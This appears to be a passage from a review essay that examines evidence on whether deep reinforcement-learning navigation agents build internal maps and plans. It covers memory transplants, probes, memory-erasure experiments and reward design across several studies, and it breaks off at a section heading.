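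The blind navigation agents' sensors give them their own position and the goal's, which is the same information the simulated ant gets from its vectors. A second agent that cut across a room the first had walked around may therefore just have been heading straight for the goal. But second agents with a transplanted memory took much more efficient routes than those with empty memories, even though both had the same sensors, and vectors don't indicate where the doors are. The ant's landmark memories don't explain the result well either, because the ant stores outward and homeward landmarks separately, whereas the transplanted memory helped equally in both directions. The work on insects is a good reason to distrust shortcuts as evidence of a map, but it doesn't account for the results of the transplant experiment.

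### A maze agent that learned little from its first visit

*A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) provided the best early evidence that maps fail to emerge in trained agents. Dhiman and colleagues argued that earlier studies had mostly measured how quickly an agent found a goal, which doesn't separate exploring well from remembering well. So they made their agent find the same goal repeatedly.

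The agent saw a maze from the inside, through a camera, and didn't know where the goal was. When it reached the goal, it earned 10 points and started again in the same maze, with the goal in the same place. It had 1,200 steps to do this as many times as it could. The researchers compared the time it took to find the goal at first with the average time it took afterwards:

ratio = (time to first visit) / (average time to each later visit)

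An agent that takes 300 steps to find the goal and then 100 steps for each return scores 3, while one that searches from scratch every time scores about 1.

Agents trained and tested in a single maze, with the goal in a new place each episode, generally scored above 1. They used what they had learned about the goal's location, though they didn't take the shortest routes back to it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes scored close to 1, even in ten mazes from their training set. In 100 new mazes, the researchers again found no measurable sign that the agents used information from their first visit. Raising the number of training mazes from 10 to 100 increased the reward in new mazes, but going from 100 to 1,000 did not. Dhiman and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned a way of exploring that worked reasonably well in any maze.

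They also put these agents in two very simple mazes, each with two routes to the goal. In one, the agent took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (±12.8 points) and tended to keep going in whatever direction it had started. In the other, it took the shorter route 42.6% of the time (±35.1 points), a margin too wide to conclude much from. The test may have been unfair, because the agents may never have practised choosing between two routes. The researchers generated the training mazes by recursive depth-first search, which normally produces mazes without loops, where only one route leads to each place.

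The agents failed even though the researchers trained them to predict depth and to detect when they had returned to a place, as well as to earn reward. Yet the result is weaker evidence against learned maps now than it was in 2018, because a similar test, the memory transplant, measured the benefit of an earlier visit to a house and found that the visit helped.

The blind agents had a large advantage, though, because they were given their exact position and the goal's, while Dhiman's agents were given neither. The DD-PPO agent with only a colour camera also did badly, even after full training. So the 2018 result may still hold for agents that have to work out their own position from images.

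### A network drawn to nearby cheese

Another reason for doubt is that different habits can earn the same reward. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that sees a whole maze from above and has no memory. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 mazes to reach a piece of cheese, which they always placed within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. So in training, going to the cheese usually meant going towards the corner as well.

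When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose, and predicted its choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the point of choice to the cheese, the walking distance between the same two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

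The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. If the agent chose by comparing the lengths of routes, it would make no difference that the cheese was close by on the other side of a wall. The agent seems to favor cheese that looks near.

The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that mark where the cheese is. When they raised one of that layer's 32,768 numbers, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that the number represented. The agent was hard to steer to some places, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

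In the Sokoban network, Bush and colleagues could change individual steps of a route. Mini's group changed only the destination and left the route to the network. They didn't look for a representation of the route, so their network could also contain a plan. Their evidence supports the sceptics on how the agent picks a goal, because training produced a mixture of habits that depends on the layout of the maze.

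### Memory for events and memory for places

Sceptics who accept that maps emerge can still argue that ordinary recurrent networks are bad at making them. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory*.

The difficulty comes from seeing the world from a moving body. Suppose a robot sees a pillar 3 metres ahead. If it turns left by 90 degrees, the pillar is 3 metres to its right. If it then goes forward 2 metres, the pillar is 3 metres to its right and 2 metres behind. The robot has to update the position of everything it remembers each time it moves. When it turns left by an angle θ, the update for each object is

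forward′ = forward × cos θ + left × sin θ

left′ = left × cos θ − forward × sin θ

The robot must therefore multiply stored numbers by numbers that depend on its latest movement. An LSTM mostly forms new memory by adding a weighted sum of its old state to a weighted sum of its input. Its gates also multiply, but only by factors between 0 and 1.

As a robot moved along a path, Yang and colleagues gave several kinds of recurrent network its exact movements and a series of landmarks, each with a label and a position relative to the robot. At the end of the path, the networks had to recall every label and work out where every landmark now was relative to the robot. They all learned to recall the labels, but the LSTM, the similar GRU and two more recent designs made large errors in the positions, especially for landmarks from early in the path.

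The researchers then added one multiplication to the LSTM. In the standard unit, new content g comes from the input x and the previous state h:

g = tanh(Wₓx + Wₕh + b)

In the new unit, a second weighted sum of the input, s, multiplies everything inside the brackets:

g = tanh(s · (Wₓx + Wₕh + b))

This greatly reduced the position errors. The researchers then trained simulated robots with depth cameras to reach goals up to 30 metres away, using the new unit in some and standard units in others. The table gives the percentage of successful trips in new environments. In these tests, the new unit also had an improved gate, which added about 2 percentage points.

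| Environment | GRU | LSTM | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 68.1 | 70.3 | 76.0 |
| Pillars | 73.6 | 78.2 | 81.0 |
| Stairs | 35.7 | 33.1 | 82.8 |
| Pits | 66.7 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Overall | 61.0 | 63.5 | 78.9 |

Overall, the new unit beat the LSTM by about 15 points, but roughly four fifths of that gain came from the stairs. In the mazes, where one would expect a map to matter most, the gain was under 6 points. The LSTM robots still completed 70% of the maze trips, so their memory must have been of some use. In one example, though, a robot kept looping between the same two points in a dead-end corridor.

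The gain also depended on training two robot policies side by side and pushing each to agree with the other, which helps stop them settling on a poor strategy early. Without this, the new unit succeeded on 65.7% of trips and the LSTM on 61.8%. Yang and colleagues explain that networks learn to remember the order of events much faster than they learn to remember places, and may come to rely on the easier kind of memory. If they are right, a network capable of building a good map can still fail to learn one from reward.

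This doesn't contradict the findings on blind agents. Those agents received all positions relative to their starting point, so a wall's coordinates didn't change when the agent turned, and an LSTM could store them once. Yang's robots received the goal's position relative to their own bodies. Ordinary recurrent networks may therefore make usable maps when their inputs are already in fixed coordinates and poor ones when they have to do the conversion themselves. This could also partly explain the mixed results with depth cameras.

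The same study gives little support to the view that robots need a map designed by engineers. Yang and colleagues compared their robot with one that used an explicit mapping system and a record of its recent path. Their robot succeeded on 78.3% of trips and the robot with the map on 60.4%, even though the map covered all directions and their robot's camera faced only forward. The path record went back only about 20 metres, too short for a robot stuck in a 30-metre corridor, so a better explicit memory might have closed the gap.

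### The cost of learning what an engineer could supply

The practical objection is that learning a map from reward takes too much experience. The DD-PPO agent needed the equivalent of 80 years of experience, much of it spent learning facts about space that engineers already know. Gupta and colleagues tried to build that knowledge into their mapper and planner, described earlier. Chaplot and colleagues tried to do the same in 2020 with Active Neural SLAM. It uses one trained network to draw a map from camera images, another to choose where to explore, and a standard algorithm to plan routes.

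The most striking evidence for such modular systems comes from Gervet and colleagues (2023), who sent a robot into six unfamiliar homes to find common objects. A modular system with learned parts succeeded 90% of the time. An end-to-end system, in which a single network turns images into actions, succeeded 23% of the time, down from 77% in simulation.

The drop from 77% to 23% suggests that the main problem was vision, and Gervet and colleagues blamed the difference between simulated and real images. In *From Seeing to Experiencing*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain how that difference can cause failures. Simulated scenes differ from real ones in texture, lighting and sensor noise, so if reinforcement learning adjusts the part of the network that processes images, that part adapts to the simulator and becomes unreliable on a real camera. To avoid this, they first train a network on 100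 hours of navigation videos, then use reinforcement learning only on added components that relate the robot's possible movements to what it sees.

The end-to-end network may therefore have had a map even though it failed in real homes, since a network that misinterprets camera images would get lost with or without one. But the failure shows an advantage of designed maps. A map that marks each patch of floor as free or blocked looks the same whether the images came from a simulator or a house, so the planner that uses it doesn't have to adapt. End-to-end systems have since done better on real robots, including Yang's, which reached goals more than 70 metres away. But He's group still think that reinforcement learning alone has had limited success at producing navigation that works widely in the real world, because it needs a lot of data and lacks useful inductive biases.

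Whether building a map is worthwhile also depends on the agent's environment. Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, using a grid where an agent must get from its home to food every day. The agent senses only the squares next to it. Some barriers move overnight, and the agent sometimes slips, which makes its estimate of its position drift. The simplest agents mix random steps with steps toward the food, guided by a sense like smell. The most sophisticated ones remember what they have encountered, build a map from it, plan a route, and replan when something blocks the way.

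In the harder environments, the agents that planned needed less than a twentieth as many steps as the simple agents. Their advantage grew with the distance to the food and the number of barriers, as long as the barriers didn't move too often and the agents didn't lose track of their position too badly. Agents that only planned could do very badly, because on the first day they didn't know where any food was and so had nothing to plan for. Madani and colleagues wrote these strategies by hand and didn't count the computation needed to plan, so their results show when a map would be useful, but not whether an agent would learn to make one.

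By this standard, PointGoal navigation gives an agent only a modest reason to build a good map. The agent makes one trip through each house, already knows where the goal is, and loses its memory when it arrives. It needs to remember enough to get out of dead ends, but gains nothing from knowing the rest of the house. A rough, selective memory like the blind agents' is about what one would expect from this reward. An agent that repeatedly had to find its way to many places in the same house would gain much more from a map. If it still failed to build one, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

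## Do agents that can see also build maps and plans?

Wijmans and colleagues found inconclusive evidence of a floor plan in the memory of an agent with a depth camera. This result limits the case for maps more than any other, though the best evidence for maps comes from the same paper.

They tested a trained DD-PPO agent. They couldn't repeat the memory transplant, because a transplant shows its effect when the second agent takes a shorter route than the first, and an agent that can see already takes nearly the shortest one. So they used only the floor-plan decoder, which they trained as before but on a different set of houses. They again compared the trained agent's memory with an untrained network's.

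| Measure of the decoded floor plan | Trained memory | Untrained memory |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

(The paper prints the first pair of figures in an unclear order. This is the order that fits its statement that the untrained network did better.)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the decoder's accuracy on open floor and its accuracy on everything else, so blind guessing scores 50%. It can disagree with intersection over union when a decoder mostly guesses. If 43 of every 100 cells are open floor and a decoder marks all 100 as open, its intersection over union is 43%, but its balanced accuracy is 50% because it is right about every open cell and wrong about all the others. The untrained network's scores are close to this pattern, so its small lead on intersection over union may mean little. The trained memory seems to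 hold some information about the layout, but 61.8% is far too low for a usable floor plan.

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that strategies like map-building emerge only when the learning problem has no "trivial" solutions. An agent with a depth camera sees walls before hitting them, so it may do well by steering toward openings roughly in the direction of the goal, which a blind agent can't do. The researchers also say a sighted agent might keep a sparser spatial memory, such as a network of linked places, and use the camera for the details.

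If the conjecture is right, the blind agents' maps don't explain DD-PPO's success. Wijmans and colleagues still present them as an explanation, though they acknowledge that the depth-camera result makes the story "a bit nuanced".

### What is in view and what is remembered

An agent's memory can represent its surroundings accurately without containing a map, if it represents only what the sensors currently show. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) provide evidence on whether an agent's memory contains a map or only this current information. They trained agents with cameras in simulated rooms. Some agents had to reach a point and received its distance and direction at every step, while others had to find a specified type of object. The memory was a GRU, a type of recurrent network, with 512 units.

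Good agents rarely bump into things or return to places they have searched, which makes it hard to test whether their memory records such events. So the researchers had a person steer through the rooms, colliding and backtracking on purpose, and fed the camera images from these paths to four trained and four untrained networks. They then trained probes to predict facts about the room from each network's memory. One set of probes predicted whether the agent could reach certain nearby spots in twelve directions.

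In the better of the two object-finding agents, the probe often predicted correctly whether the spot straight ahead was free. Given one free spot and one blocked spot, it would score the free one as more likely to be free about 75% of the time, and it did much worse with the untrained networks. Its accuracy fell for spots off to the side and was lowest for the spot directly behind the agent. A map would include that spot, since the agent has often just come from there, so the memory seems mostly to reflect what the camera shows. It does hold some history, because the probes could also predict whether the agent had been at its present location before, and they did this better than with untrained networks.

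In the agents that had to reach a point, probes could detect free and blocked spots in every direction, but they could also do this in untrained networks. To find out why, Dwivedi and colleagues blanked out the camera and left only the target's distance and direction. The spots behind the agent were then the easiest to detect. This makes sense because a change in the distance to the target means the agent has moved, so the spot it left must be free. An untrained network passes on enough of its input for a probe to detect this.

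The trained point-reaching agents also encoded their distance from where they started, which Dwivedi and colleagues call progress. To test whether the agents used any of this information, the researchers held selected units at their average value while the agent navigated. The paper's abstract refers to masking individual neurons, but the reported experiments masked groups of 6 to 50.

| Agent | Units masked | Effect |
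|---|---|---|
| Object-finding | 10 most useful for reading whether the target is visible | Much less efficient routes |
| Object-finding | Those most useful for reading free and blocked spots | Somewhat less efficient routes, but more successes |
| Point-reaching | 50 most useful for reading free and blocked spots | Almost none |
| Point-reaching | 50 most useful for reading distance from the start | Success falls nearly to zero |

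Six of the 50 units masked in the last row also encoded the distance to the target, and masking only those six caused a drastic drop in performance. The experiment therefore shows that the agent relies on its distance to the target, which is unsurprising, but doesn't show that it relies on its record of progress.

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a more capable agent on a real robot. The robot has a colour camera, depth sensors that measure the distance to obstacles, and estimates of its own position. The agent's memory is a two-layer GRU. The researchers trained the network for 500 million steps in a simulator that imitated how the robot speeds up, slows down and turns. In a real building, the agent then reached 92.5% of its goals, averaged over four runs of 20 trips. An agent trained with the same commands, but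 in a simulation where speed changed instantly, reached only 10%. The study used 262 real trips in total.

Janny and colleagues trained a probe to map which parts of the floor were free or blocked in a 3 by 3 metre square around the robot, using only the network's memory. They trained the probe on simulated houses, then tested it on the test building, both in simulation and with recordings from the real robot. Overlaid on the building's floor plan, the probe's maps from many trips matched it well, even around doors and glass walls.

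This readout is better than the one Wijmans and colleagues got from their depth-camera agent, but the test was less demanding. Each drawing reaches only 1.5 metres from the robot in each direction, and the researchers joined the drawings into a plan of the building using position data from outside the memory. The drawings also had large errors in the sensors' dead zone, the area near the robot that the sensors can't cover, though a robot that remembered the walls it had just passed could have filled in much of that zone. Janny and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, which matters because untrained networks did well in both of the other studies. The probe may therefore be reading little more than the robot's current view.

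### Navigating with three seconds of memory

Erasing an agent's memory is a more direct way to find out how much the agent depends on it. Janny and colleagues set the robot's memory to zero at regular intervals during its trips. Each time, they restated the goal relative to the robot's current position, so the robot didn't lose track of where it was going.

| When the researchers cleared the memory | Success | SPL |
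|---|---|---|
| Only within 2 metres of the goal | 100% | 0.633 |
| Also every 30 seconds | 85% | 0.589 |
| Also every 10 seconds | 80% | 0.599 |
| Also every 3 seconds | 75% | 0.559 |

The first row shows the robot's normal setting. When the researchers never cleared the memory, the robot tended to stop too early and succeeded only 40% of the time, so by the end of a trip the memory did more harm than good.

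Forgetting probably lowers the success rate less than the table suggests. The 100% comes from 14 trips, and the same robot averaged 92.5% over 80. The other rows can't come from 14 trips, since no number of successes out of 14 gives 85% or 75%. If they come from 20 trips each, the difference between clearing the memory every 30 seconds and every 3 seconds is two trips.

Memory still helped, because without it the robot forgot which parts of the building it had explored and got stuck. But a robot with at most three seconds of memory still reached three out of four goals, whereas the blind agents almost always failed without memory. This supports the first half of the conjecture, that an agent that can see has an easy solution that earns most of the reward. It doesn't settle the second half, that the easy solution prevents a map from forming.

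### Going back to a place

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), agents have more reason to remember places than they would on a single trip to one point. The agent lives in ForageWorld, a simulated grid of 96 by 96 squares, and sees only a 9 by 11 window around itself. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators. Cows run out where the agent has been eating, so it must leave and come back later. The layout is new in every episode.

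The reward at each step is

r = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

Each sign is +1 when that level is above 5, half its maximum, and −1 when it is below. The agent therefore earns 0.5 per step when all four levels are high, and nothing for reaching any particular place. It learns about places only insofar as that helps it stay fed and alive. The network was a GRU with 512 units, trained for 3 billion steps.

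In a new world, the agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, much as ants do when they lose their nest. They then began to return by fairly direct routes to food patches they had found earlier. Agents without a recurrent memory got trapped in small loops and died much sooner. Since most of the world is out of view, an agent that heads straight back to a distant patch must remember something about the patch's location.

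Simmons-Edler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices that five agents made about which patch to return to. The agents favoured patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and slightly avoided those where they had met more predators. The researchers interpret this as the agents weighing several remembered factors. However, the model didn't include the distance to each patch. A patch visited recently is often close by, and an agent that wanders is more likely to find a meal where there are many cows, so some of these preferences could appear without any weighing.

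The direct return trips are better evidence of spatial memory, but they don't require a map. Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant also goes straight back to food, using a stored vector and a running total of its movements. The foraging agents had a similar total available, because they were also trained to predict their position relative to the start.

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025), an agent repeatedly finds its way to the same goal in a 10 by 10 maze with randomly placed obstacles. Its only input is a 3 by 3 view of the squares around it. Whenever it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its memory, a GRU with 128 units. Training scored each network only on the length of its last route. Like the other agents, this one learned from reward, but it was trained with an evolution strategy, which tries many randomly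 altered copies of a network and shifts the weights toward the copies that score best.

In 10,000 new mazes, the trained agent reached the goal 96% of the time. Its final route had an optimality of 0.92, where 1 is the shortest possible. Its first routes were often roundabout and later ones were shorter, so it clearly benefited from its earlier visits. Dhiman and colleagues had looked for the same benefit in maze agents with cameras and found none. Li and Liu's task is easier in one way, because the agent moves up, down, left and right without turning, so it never has to recalculate where things are relative to its heading.

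### Copying a memory into the same network

Li and Liu then tested whether the memory causes this improvement. They first looked for the parts of the memory that reflect the agent's route. They turned each route into a small image and used canonical correlation analysis, a method that finds combinations of network units that vary together with combinations of pixels. The first ten pairs of combinations each had a correlation above 0.8. A comparison network, whose activity was random except that it produced suitable actions, matched the images only in the first few pairs. The trained network's memory therefore reflects more of the route than just the next move.

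They then recorded the memory state from the agent's best route through a maze, loaded it into the network at the start of a new attempt, and measured how many steps the agent took to settle on a successful route.

| Memory at the start | Typical number of steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Normal | about 250 |
| Copied from the best route | about 50 |
| Copied, with everything except the route-related parts randomised | about 50 |
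| Copied, with only the route-related parts randomised | about 250 |

The route-related parts of the memory are therefore enough to give the agent the full benefit, and without them the benefit disappears. (The paper's introduction also says that disturbing these parts doubles path length and halves success, but its results give no figures for this.)

This shows that an agent uses its own memory, which the memory transplant between blind agents couldn't show. Here the memory goes back into the same network, with no extra training, and changes the network's behavior.

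The experiment can't show that the memory is a map, because the start and the goal stay the same and a remembered route would help just as much. Other results in the paper fit a remembered route fairly well. After enough practice, the agent's position and memory repeat in a stable cycle. When the researchers replaced observations from the real maze with a replay of those from a good route, the network returned to the same cycle from many different starting states. To find out whether the memory contains more than a route, one could copy it into the agent and then move the goal or start the agent from a square off its usual path.

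### Looking a few seconds ahead

Planning requires predicting the results of actions. Learning to do this helps a fast robot because it can't stop at once, and Janny and colleagues' robot makes only three decisions per second. To see whether the network had learned how the robot moves, Janny and colleagues changed the simulated robot's damping, response time or top speed, and in other tests added noise to its wheel readings. To compare these changes, they measured how far each would shift the robot's path over five seconds of identical commands.

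Noise in the wheel readings hurt performance the most, but changes in response time and damping were almost as harmful. Janny and colleagues infer that the network predicts where its commands will take the robot and then corrects the prediction with its sensors, as a Kalman filter does in conventional robotics. This result alone is weak evidence for that, because a network that predicted nothing and had only learned when to slow down for one particular robot would also do badly with a different one.

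The researchers also tested for prediction directly, using probes to estimate the robot's position at each of the next 20 steps, or about six seconds, from its memory at a single moment. The simulated robot can cover about six metres in that time at full speed. A linear probe given only the memory was off by 0.77 metres on average in houses it had not seen. In the examples shown, its estimates followed the robot's path well at first and then diverged from it.

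A second probe had an error of only 0.44 metres, but it received extra information. As the formula is written, the probe predicts the robot's position at a given step from inputs that include the goal and the action the robot takes one step earlier, so it is told part of what the robot will do. A third probe had an error of 0.56 metres. For this one, the researchers ran the network's own memory update forward without new observations, using a small trained network to make up for the missing input.

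Janny and colleagues conclude that the memory contains a short-range plan, since predicting the robot's future position requires knowing what it will do. They may be right, but the memory also contains the robot's current speed and the direction of the goal. Someone who knew only those two things could guess that the robot will keep going and gradually turn toward its goal, and would often be right. They don't report how accurate such a guess would be.

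The foraging agents raise the same problem over longer periods. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate the distance and direction from an agent's current position to its past and future positions. They trained the probes on the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the rest. The probes beat the baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. For agents trained without the extra position target, the probes did no better than the baseline.

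That baseline was easy to beat because it assumed only that the agent moves by its average displacement at each step. The world has edges, and the agent starts in the middle. If an agent is near the eastern edge now, it was probably further west 100 steps ago and will probably be further west 100 steps from now. A probe that can read the agent's present position could therefore make better than average guesses in both directions without detecting any memory or plan. A fairer baseline would be a probe that receives the agent's true position and recent movement but not its memory.

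Janny and colleagues' robot shows some signs of looking further ahead. In training, it learned to make a value estimate, a running prediction of how much reward is still to come. On one trip, people were blocking the door on the robot's route. The estimate fell as the robot searched for a way round and became negative among some glass panels. When the robot gave up and turned back toward another door, the estimate rose sharply. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent tracks its place in a plan made up of whole paths. But this is a single trip, and an agent can expect more reward after turning round without having compared the two routes beforehand.

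Other trips suggest that the robot doesn't compare routes well. On one, it turned into an area with no way through to the goal, although a person could have seen this from the starting point. Janny and colleagues call this "tunnel vision". On another trip, the walking route was much longer than the straight line to the goal, and the robot failed every time. Janny and colleagues report no evidence of correct long-term plans. Neither they nor Simmons-Edler's group repeated the most convincing part of the work on Sokoban, which was to alter a predicted path in the agent's memory and see whether the agent would follow the new one.

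### Does the conjecture survive?

| Study | Senses | Task | Memory | What probes or comparisons found in the memory | Intervention on the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues, depth-camera agent | Depth camera, exact position | Reach a point in a new house | LSTM | Floor plan, with mixed results | None |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | Camera; also the target's distance and direction in the point task | Reach a point or find an object in a room | GRU, 512 units | Free spots nearby, the target, places visited, distance from the start | Masked groups of units |
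| Janny and colleagues | Colour camera, depth sensors, position estimates | Reach a point in a real building | GRU, two layers | Free floor within 1.5 metres, position up to 6 seconds ahead | Cleared the whole memory |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | 9 by 11 squares of a 96 by 96 world | Survive by foraging | GRU, 512 units | Positions up to 50–100 steps back and ahead | None on its contents |
| Li and Liu | 3 by 3 squares of a 10 by 10 maze | Reach the same goal repeatedly | GRU, 128 units | Shape of the route | Copied it, and randomised parts of it |

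These studies don't refute the conjecture, mainly because none of them really tests it. An agent that sees well and could easily earn its reward without a map, but has one anyway, would refute it. The agents with the widest view, from Janny's and Dwivedi's groups, mostly show a record of what is near them or in view. The clearest signs of a lasting memory for places or routes come from the foraging and maze agents, which see only a small part of their world and have to return to places they can no longer see. The maze agent sees only the squares next to it, which is closer to touch than to sight.

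The conjecture predicts that pattern, but the studies differ in many other ways that could explain it. The foraging agents had an extra training target for position, and the maze agents were trained by a different method. The conjecture is also vague, because nobody has said in advance which solutions count as trivial. If a sighted agent turned out to have a map, a defender could always reply that its task must have been hard.

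The floor-plan result has other possible explanations. A sighted agent that walks almost straight to its goal sees less of the house than one that enters side rooms by mistake, so it may have less to remember. The agent may also store the layout in a form that the decoder can't read, such as the network of linked places that Wijmans and colleagues suggest.

A better experiment would vary only how far the agent can see. Researchers could train otherwise identical agents in the same houses with depth cameras that reach 0, 1, 3 or 10 metres. They would then lead every agent along the same paths, as Dwivedi and colleagues did, so that each had the same chance to learn the layout, and give each agent's memory to a second, blind agent. This would avoid the problem that stopped Wijmans and colleagues from using the transplant on sighted agents, because a blind agent that starts with an empty memory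 has plenty of room to improve. Unlike in *Learning with a Mole*, the blind agent would be used only for testing.

If the conjecture is right, the memories should become less useful to the blind agent as the camera's range increases. If a far-sighted agent's memory is as useful as a blind agent's, the conjecture is wrong, and the floor-plan decoder missed a map that was there. A second version would keep the longest range but make sight insufficient, by switching the camera off at unpredictable moments or by sending the agent to many places in the same house. If useful memories appeared only then, it would mean that agents that can see are able to learn maps when sight alone is not enough for the task.

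## How much structure did the designers still supply?

Wijmans and colleagues write that their experiment with blind agents "provides no inductive bias towards mapping". They mean that their network has no built-in map component, that nobody trained it to draw a map, and that it learned only from the reward. The claim can't be literally true of any agent that copes with new houses, because a learner that favoured no kind of solution over any other would have no basis for choosing an action in a place it had never been. The designers still supplied the inputs, the reward and the training houses. Elsewhere in the paper, Wijmans and colleagues describe the result more carefully, as showing that LSTMs "learn mapping when given location and trained in many environments".

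Guez and colleagues accept that DRC, their Sokoban network, has inductive biases, which they call "weak but common". They deny only that it has any special structure for planning.

Some structure makes a map more useful without doing any of the mapping. Removing the agent's camera, for example, is an inductive bias by the definition used here, but the blind agent still has to build the map itself. Structure that does part of the mapping, such as a sensor that gives the agent its position, weakens a claim of emergence more.

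### Knowing where you are

An agent has to know its own position before it can record where a wall is. The blind agents never had to work out their position, because software outside the network added up their movements (a process biologists call path integration) and gave the network the total.

Path integration is hard to do well because small errors build up. If an agent's estimate of its heading is off by 5 degrees, its estimated position will be wrong by about 1.7 metres after a walk of 20 metres. A map made from such estimates could show a doorway where there is solid wall.

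Blind mole rats, which inspired the experiment, also track their position by path integration, so the sensor isn't an unnatural advantage. But the agents' readings were exact, without the drift in a mole rat's estimates.

Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* that agents with a 99.6% success rate in ideal conditions, which include a position sensor, succeed only 0.3% of the time when they have no such sensor and their cameras and movements are noisy.

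Either the noise or the missing sensor could explain that collapse. To separate the two, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, trained the same kind of network as DD-PPO with noisy movements and a noisy depth camera, but with exact position readings. The network succeeded on 99.8% of trips in new buildings, so the noise was not the main cause.

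They then replaced the sensor with a second network, which compared successive camera images to estimate how far the robot had moved and turned, a method known as visual odometry. This second network learned from image pairs labelled with the true movement, not from reward. The researchers made the replacement only at test time and did not retrain the navigation network.

| Source of the position readings | Success in new buildings from the training dataset | Success in buildings from another dataset |
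|---|---|---|
| Exact sensor | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Visual odometry, best version | 96.0% | 79.4% |
| Visual odometry, first version | 64.0% | not reported |

The rise from 64% to 96% came entirely from better position estimates, since the network that chose the actions stayed the same. On a real robot, the system reached only one goal in nine, though it got 92% of the way on average. Its main difficulty seemed to be stopping close enough to the goal.

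Partsey and colleagues conclude that navigation may not require an explicit map, meaning one designed by engineers. They add that it might still require a map indirectly, if an agent needs one to keep track of its position for long. Either way, their network did not learn through reward how to locate itself.

The real robot that Janny and colleagues studied may have this indirect need. It receives one position estimate from its wheels and another from AMCL, standard software that uses a laser scanner. AMCL normally matches the scan to a map of the building made in advance, though Janny and colleagues don't describe one. When they replaced AMCL with a system that compared the robot's camera images with 12,000 stored pictures of the building, success fell from 100% to 43% on 14 trips, mainly because the robot didn't stop precisely enough.

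In a separate analysis, the wheel readings and depth scans contributed much more to the robot's success than AMCL did. The robot may therefore need AMCL mostly for the last few metres. Janny and colleagues conclude that localisation from vision "does not emerge from the RL loss alone".

### A reward computed from the floor plan

As with DD-PPO, the simulator needed the true floor plan to compute the blind agents' reward. At every step before the last, it was

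rₜ = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ − 0.001

where d is the distance to the goal along the shortest walkable path. Suppose the goal is 3 metres to the east, behind a wall, and the only door is to the west. A step west earns 0.249 and a step east costs 0.251, although the agent has no way to sense which is right. If d were the straight-line distance, the agent would earn a reward for walking toward the wall.

Over a whole trip, these rewards hardly depend on the route. Whatever the agent loses by entering a dead end, it gets back on the way out. Without discounting, the total is the starting distance minus the final distance, minus 0.001 for each step. The rewards' main benefit is quick feedback. Without the progress reward, the agent would receive only the bonus of 2.5 for stopping at the goal. With γ = 0.99, that bonus is worth 2.5 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.016, to an agent 500 steps away, so the agent would learn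 little from it about which way to turn at the start.

The reward can't explain what the agents remember about a test house, because they receive none during tests. But it may explain why they learned to store such information. Wijmans and colleagues report no agents that learned from the arrival bonus alone, so their results don't show whether a map would have emerged if the floor plan had not been used in training.

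Partsey's and Janny's groups used the same kind of progress reward, and Janny's also subtracted 0.1 for each collision. The Sokoban agents had less help, since they earned a point for pushing a box onto a target even though the push could be a mistake. The reward in ForageWorld, the simulated foraging world, has no term based on location.

### One house or many

The blind agents trained in a single house memorised its shortest paths and failed in new houses. Wijmans and colleagues ran this control separately in three houses, with the same network and training method as before. The agents' average SPL in training was 0.99, and they didn't follow walls.

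But the researchers changed two things at once. They trained each agent in one house instead of hundreds, and they gave it coordinates fixed to the building. In the main experiment, the coordinates were measured from the agent's starting point. The table shows what an ideal blind agent would have to work out during a trip in each case.

| Training | Coordinates fixed to the building | Coordinates relative to the start |
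|---|---|---|
| One house | Nothing, since its position and the goal determine the best move | Where in the house it started |
| Hundreds of houses | Which house it is in | The layout around it, or the house and the starting point |

Wijmans and colleagues tested only the top left and bottom right cases, which differ in both the variety of houses and the coordinates. Their control shows that an LSTM doesn't map every house it is trained in, but it can't show which of these differences determines whether the LSTM forms a map.

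Both changes make memorised routes less useful. Suppose one house has a wall three metres north of the start and another has a hallway there. The network's weights are the same in both houses, so a fixed response to that position will be wrong in one of them. The agent can respond correctly in both only if its memory differs between them.

Variety removes one alternative to a map, but it doesn't force an agent to build a map. Following walls works in any house, and the agents that Dhiman and colleagues trained in 1,000 mazes seem to have learned a general way of exploring.

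In Sokoban, training on a variety of levels also helps the agent learn to play in the first place. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of the levels they trained on than networks with larger training sets did. The researchers think a larger set gives the agent a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones.

ForageWorld's layouts vary too, but the size of the world and the compass directions never change, so the agents did not have to work out which way was north. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that this fixed size and orientation is why a single probe could decode an agent's position in many different worlds.

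### A memory with the shape of the board

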